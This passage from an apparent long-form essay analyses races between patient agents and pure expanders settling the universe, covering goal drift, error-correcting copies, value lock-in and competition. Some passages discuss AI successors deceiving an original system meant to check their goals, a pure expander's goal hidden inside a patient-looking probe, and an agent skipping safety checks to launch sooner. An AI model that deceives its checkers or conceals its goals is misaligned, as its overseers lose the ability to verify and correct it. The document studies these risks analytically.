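| Rivals with simpler goals can join forces more easily | Christiano | Share |
| Other goals are easier to argue for | Both | Share, if its supporters change sides |
| It pays to keep its goal from changing | Carlsmith | Speed, probably very little |
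| Its heirs want something else | Christiano | Neither, but the plan fails |

(Christiano's remaining point is that civilisations like ours may exist in simulations. He saw no particular reason why this would stop one agent from copying another.)

### What an agent can't put off

Looking after the people alive today needn't take much energy, because the Earth intercepts less than half a billionth of the Sun's light. Suppose a patient agent leaves the Earth its sunlight and uses the rest to launch ships at 99% of light speed, while a rival ten light-years away uses all the light of a similar star. If both send the same number of ships, the patient agent's ships are about six weeks behind at the horizon, and its share falls from 50% to about 49.5%.

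Spending most of one's resources on the present is much worse. Christiano gives the example of AI systems that control 1% of the world's resources. Suppose they spend all of it on influencing the future, while humans spend only a tenth of their 99% on that. The AI systems could then end up with about 10% of the influence. Christiano considered this a one-time advantage and thought the majority might take it back, for instance by taxing savers.

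Having less launch energy could be decisive in a race between galaxies. A ship launched with a tenth of its rival's energy travels at 78% of light speed when the rival travels at 99%. Against a neighbour ten light-years away, the slower agent ends up with a sphere only 21 light-years in radius. But if heat limits everyone to the same top speed, a tenth of a solar system's resources might easily be enough for all the ships an agent needs.

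Fragile people are a bigger problem when a rival makes threats. Christiano imagines a rival that threatens to release an engineered plague or destroy the ecosystems that humans depend on. He thinks freezing people until the danger has passed would work, though most people would hate it. An agent that takes orders from a living person is also vulnerable because a rival can try to change that person's mind. The person could refuse to talk to anyone outside a tightly controlled setting, but few people would want to live like that.

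### Launching first and thinking later

Wanting time to think hurts an agent most when its rivals are close. In a comment on Carlsmith's talk, Greenblatt worries that a race to launch would put reflective people at a disadvantage and leave too little time to set up safeguards everywhere.

However, an agent can launch first and do much of its thinking afterwards. Shulman's probes could carry an instruction to wait for further orders. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill, describes probes that build radio telescopes on arrival to receive such orders. By Ord's figures, an agent that launched today and then reflected for a million years could still send its conclusions to more than 99.9% of the reachable universe, or to about 80% if it reflected for a billion years.

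This works for deciding what to build but not for deciding whether to expand at all. It also means that anyone who captured the transmitter, or persuaded its owners to change their goals, could redirect every settlement still waiting for orders.

### Refusing to copy a rival

An agent that won't break its word or strike first can build the same ships as its rival, but it can't use the same sabotage. This is probably the greatest disadvantage before anyone leaves home, when one faction might still be able to stop another from launching. The disadvantage is much smaller once the ships are on their way to different galaxies.

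How much an objection to suffering would slow an agent's expansion depends on how strict the objection is. A commenter on Shulman's essay asked whether the probes themselves might suffer, for instance if running out of energy felt like starving. Shulman replied that probes would consist mostly of engines, fuel and shielding, with little room for computing, so even very unhappy probes would hardly change total welfare. If half the Sun's mass could send a small ship to every reachable star, as estimated earlier, the race would use less than one part in 10²² of the matter gained. An agent that weighs suffering against later happiness would probably join such a race. One that refuses to cause any suffering would need probes that can't suffer, and would fall behind if those were slower.

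A commenter on Christiano's essay suggested that a rival might use methods that cause suffering so that others couldn't copy it. Christiano replied that it wasn't clear this was possible.

An agent can also copy a rival's recklessness, but doing so is dangerous. Suppose skipping safety checks would let it launch a year earlier but carry a 10% chance of destroying it. Against a rival ten light-years away, waiting a year would cut its share from 50% to 45%, and skipping the checks would cut its expected share by the same amount, so it should skip them if the risk is below 10%. If the rival is very close, a year's delay could lose the agent nearly everything, so even a very cautious agent might have reason to take large risks of destroying itself.

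An audience member asked Carlsmith whether such handicaps might affect bad agents as often as good ones. He admitted that he chooses the rival in his argument, and that many bad agents would also have scruples or weaknesses. He saw some hope in this, because the competitors that arise may not include the most dangerous one he can imagine.

### Copying the plan without mistakes

A goal that can wait still has to survive until it is acted on. Shulman expected such goals to survive because computers can copy information far more accurately than animals pass on their genes. A machine can store several copies of its instructions, compare them regularly and repair any that differ.

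Shulman guesses that the extra instruction takes up one gigabyte, or 8 billion bits, for each exabyte the probe carries. Suppose damage flips each stored bit with a probability of one in a million per year, and the probe uses whichever value most of its copies hold. With three copies, the chance of an uncorrected error somewhere in the gigabyte is about 2.4% a year. With 15 copies, an uncorrected error requires at least eight copies to have the same bit flipped in the same year. If 10²² settlements each kept 15 copies for 100 billion years, the chance of at least one uncorrected error would be about 5%.

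This assumes that errors occur independently in each copy and that the machinery for comparing copies keeps working. It also protects only the stored instruction. A mind that keeps learning might interpret the same words differently or find a reason to ignore them.

### How many generations would there be?

Hanson's selection argument relies on variety among settlers, which copying errors could increase. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* draws on Hanson's work to suggest that goals that don't help settlers reproduce might gradually disappear, much as whales lost their feet.

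Carlsmith worries about a more gradual change, in which agents start to value growth or power for its own sake. If each step in that direction makes an agent slightly more competitive, a population could drift towards pure expansion without anyone choosing it.

How serious this is depends on how many generations there are. Suppose a fraction u of new settlements loses the original goal in each generation. Suppose also that settlements without it found 1 + s new ones for every one that a faithful settlement founds. After n generations, the ratio of drifted to faithful settlements at the frontier is about

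(u / s) × [(1 + s)ⁿ − 1].

The table uses an error rate of one in a million and an advantage of 1%. In the last column, copying is perfect, but 1% of the frontier settlements were pure expanders from the start.

| Route | Generations | Drifted settlements | Pure expanders, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct launches | 3 | 0.0003% | 1.03% |
| A stop every billion years | about 50 | 0.006% | 1.6% |
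| From each galaxy to the next | about 1,700 | 99.95% | over 99.99% |
| From each star to the next | over a billion | practically all | practically all |

(The third row uses Ord's count of 20 billion reachable galaxies, which puts neighbouring galaxies about 10 million light-years apart on average.)

Direct launches leave almost no time for selection to work. Forethought's essay supports that route, estimating that the energy the Sun emits in minutes or hours could send small, very fast spacecraft to every star in the Milky Way and every other reachable galaxy.

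More accurate copying also helps, though less than one might expect when there are many generations. Drifted settlements make up half of the frontier after roughly

ln(s/u) / ln(1 + s)

generations. With an error rate of one in a million, that is about 930. Reducing the error rate to one in 10²⁰ raises it only to about 4,200. That is enough for a civilisation that moves from galaxy to galaxy, but far too few for one that moves from star to star.

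The 1% advantage is a guess, and the result depends heavily on it. A patient settlement behaves just like a pure expander until it is time to convert, so one that only forgets to convert may gain no advantage. With no advantage, drifted settlements would make up only about 0.2% of the frontier after 1,700 generations. Selection favours forgetting only if it also changes what settlers do earlier, such as making them burn more or stop checking their own goals. The model also mixes all the settlements together. In real space, a successful lineage can grow only at the edge of its territory, which slows selection.

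Shulman's argument is much weaker against pure expanders who were there from the start. Error correction preserves their goal as well as anyone else's. If there are many generations and pure expanders have a lasting advantage, patient agents can avoid losing only by stopping them from launching, making a deal with them or holding territory that the expanders can't take.

### Can anyone fix a goal for billions of years?

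Human institutions have a poor record of keeping their original purposes, partly because their leaders die. *Weak point in most important century* points out that a lot changes whenever power passes from one person to another, and that very long periods contain many handovers. Digital people needn't age or die, so they could avoid these handovers.

*AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, examines how this might work. According to the summary in Forethought's essay, a ruling power would write down the rules it wanted to preserve, build an AI system whose goal was to enforce them, and keep copies of that system in several places. As the working versions learned and changed, the ruling power would restart the original to check whether they still had the same goal. MacAskill compares this to bringing back the ghosts of the American founders to interpret their constitution.

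A patient agent could put such an original in every probe to check its successors. This would address the problem of minds that learn, which copying alone can't solve. But the original might misunderstand a situation nobody foresaw, and its successors might become clever enough to deceive it. Once galaxies lose contact, each would also have to do these checks without help from the others.

The agent doesn't have to freeze everything it values. Hanson's *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* describes MacAskill's earlier idea of lock-in as the point when the values that control actions stop changing. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman use a looser definition, under which a feature is locked in once far fewer outcomes remain likely. This looser kind of lock-in is enough for a patient agent, which could leave open what it will eventually build as long as it remains very likely to build something worthwhile.

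MacAskill also argues that a short period of control can grow into a very long one. A government that is secure for 10 years might use them to secure the next 20, then the next 40, and so on. At that rate, 34 periods would cover more than 100 billion years. If each period had a 99% chance of success, the whole series would have about a 71% chance. Renewing control every 10 years at the same odds would almost certainly fail, because it would take 10 billion renewals.

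The chance of failure might not keep falling like this. *Until the stars burn out* suggests that a locked-in state could have a steady chance of ending, and that a smarter AI system might be more willing to end it, just as people might give up factory farming once they decide it conflicts with their values. If the chance of ending is the same every year and such a state lasts 100 billion years on average, it has a 37% chance of surviving that long. To raise that to 90%, the risk of ending would have to be about one in a trillion per year.

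A patient agent can improve its odds by converting its inner territory before it reaches the last galaxy. If it does this after 30 billion years, the plan has a 74% chance of surviving until then under the same steady risk. It could also convert some places much earlier, in case it changes its mind later.

### Three ways to keep competition from deciding

Assadi uses "evolutionary future" to mean a future in which competition leads to a world almost nobody would have chosen. The main historical example is the spread of farming. Early farmers were less healthy than hunter-gatherers but more numerous, so they tended to win fights over land.

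Assadi describes three conditions that could prevent such a future: a world government, strong cooperation between independent powers, or a strong advantage for defenders. If competition is bound to decide the future when all three are absent, the probability of an evolutionary future is at least

P(no world government) × P(no strong cooperation) × P(no defensive advantage),

where each probability assumes that the earlier conditions have failed. Someone who puts each at 50% should expect an evolutionary future with a probability of at least 12.5%. Assadi offers no estimate, but argues that anyone who dismisses the possibility must be very confident that at least one condition will hold.

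Shulman's plan belongs under the third condition because it relies on distance to keep patient agents safe once they stop competing. Assadi notes that this might also require people to give up consumption today for benefits far in the future.

Assadi warns that even a million years of world government would cover only a tiny fraction of the time that life on Earth has left, but the government might need to last only long enough to send patient probes to every reachable galaxy. Any pure expanders that came later would find those galaxies occupied and would have to conquer them.

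Independent powers could instead agree on what their probes may do. They would face two problems that often prevent peace between countries. Each side may hide how strong it is, and neither can be sure that a rival strengthened by the deal won't make new demands. Assadi discusses possible remedies, including robots that both sides build together to enforce a treaty.

Checking those robots, or the probes themselves, could be very hard. In 2015, the Underhanded C Contest asked programmers to write nuclear inspection software that looked correct to expert readers but secretly gave false results. The winning program changed how much data the inspection compared, so an object with very little nuclear material could pass as a warhead. Someone might similarly hide a pure expander's goal inside a patient-looking probe. Forethought's essay expresses more hope that future researchers will be able to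 read an AI system's goals directly.

### The price of control

Any plan to stop people from launching pure expanders needs somebody with the power to enforce it. Carlsmith finds this frightening. Enforcement might mean banning certain kinds of minds, or limiting space travel, reproduction, technology and weapons. He compares it to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children because a prophecy said they would overthrow him.

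Those in control might also be cruel or incompetent, or stop anyone from learning and experimenting. Assadi cites the economist Bryan Caplan's warning that a worldwide dictatorship could stagnate without falling behind anyone, and might even become more stable by stagnating.

Carlsmith still concludes that the best futures probably require a good deal of control over pure expanders. He isn't certain that a world run by them would be worthless, because they would have to be intelligent enough to build spaceships and solve new problems, and consciousness might come with that intelligence. He is less hopeful about pleasure and beauty, and thinks the result could be bad enough that we shouldn't simply let it happen.

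The limit on expansion could shorten how long strict control is needed, because a ban on launching pure expanders matters most until patient ships have claimed nearly everything within reach. If ships launch directly from home, much of the control could be in one place. It would have to be very strict, though, because a single secret launch might be enough to start a rival civilisation. If every settlement could launch ships, the ban would have to cover every settlement.

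Another audience member asked what would happen if a civilisation that had restrained itself met aliens that hadn't. Carlsmith agreed that it would lose or get caught in an arms race, though he guesses that there are no aliens near enough to meet. The danger depends on what the civilisation has restrained, since it can ban valuing expansion for its own sake without building slower ships.

### What does a pure expander do when nothing is left to reach?

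A pure expander's behaviour at the end of the growth phase depends on what it valued about expanding. If it wants as many copies of itself as possible, it will want to convert its territory into copies, so it will have the same reasons as any patient agent to avoid waste and make deals.

If the expander only wants to own as much matter as possible, it can keep what it has and guard it. A patient agent might still offer it a good bargain, because matter can sometimes be used without being taken away. Suppose each side holds half of the reachable universe, and the patient agent wants energy to support happy lives. Fusing all the hydrogen in ordinary matter fresh from the Big Bang would use up only about 0.53% of that matter's mass. If all the matter were of this kind, the patient agent could rent the expander's half and replace the lost mass from its own. It would give up about a quarter of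 a percent of the reachable universe and gain the use of nearly twice as much matter.

The expander would have to trust its tenants not to arm themselves, and the tenants would have to trust the expander not to evict them. The two sides would also need to be able to reach each other. If a single border divides their territories, most tenants would have to move in before the groups of galaxies drift apart. Trade and war would both be much easier if each side held territory in every group.

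An expander that enjoys using things up may start burning its remaining stars at once. If it doesn't care what the energy is used for, both sides might still benefit, because the patient agent could use the energy to support happy lives while the expander enjoyed watching its fuel disappear. This wouldn't work if the expander wanted to burn everything faster than anyone could use the energy.

The hardest neighbour to keep peace with would be one that is satisfied only while it is growing. It would gain nothing from peace once all resources were claimed, so it might attack even when its chances were poor. The patient agent could try offering it a small tribute. An agent that gave up a trillionth of its remaining holdings each year would still have about 86% after 150 billion years, when neighbouring groups of galaxies lose contact. But the expander might demand more, and if the two shared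 a group, the tribute would never end.
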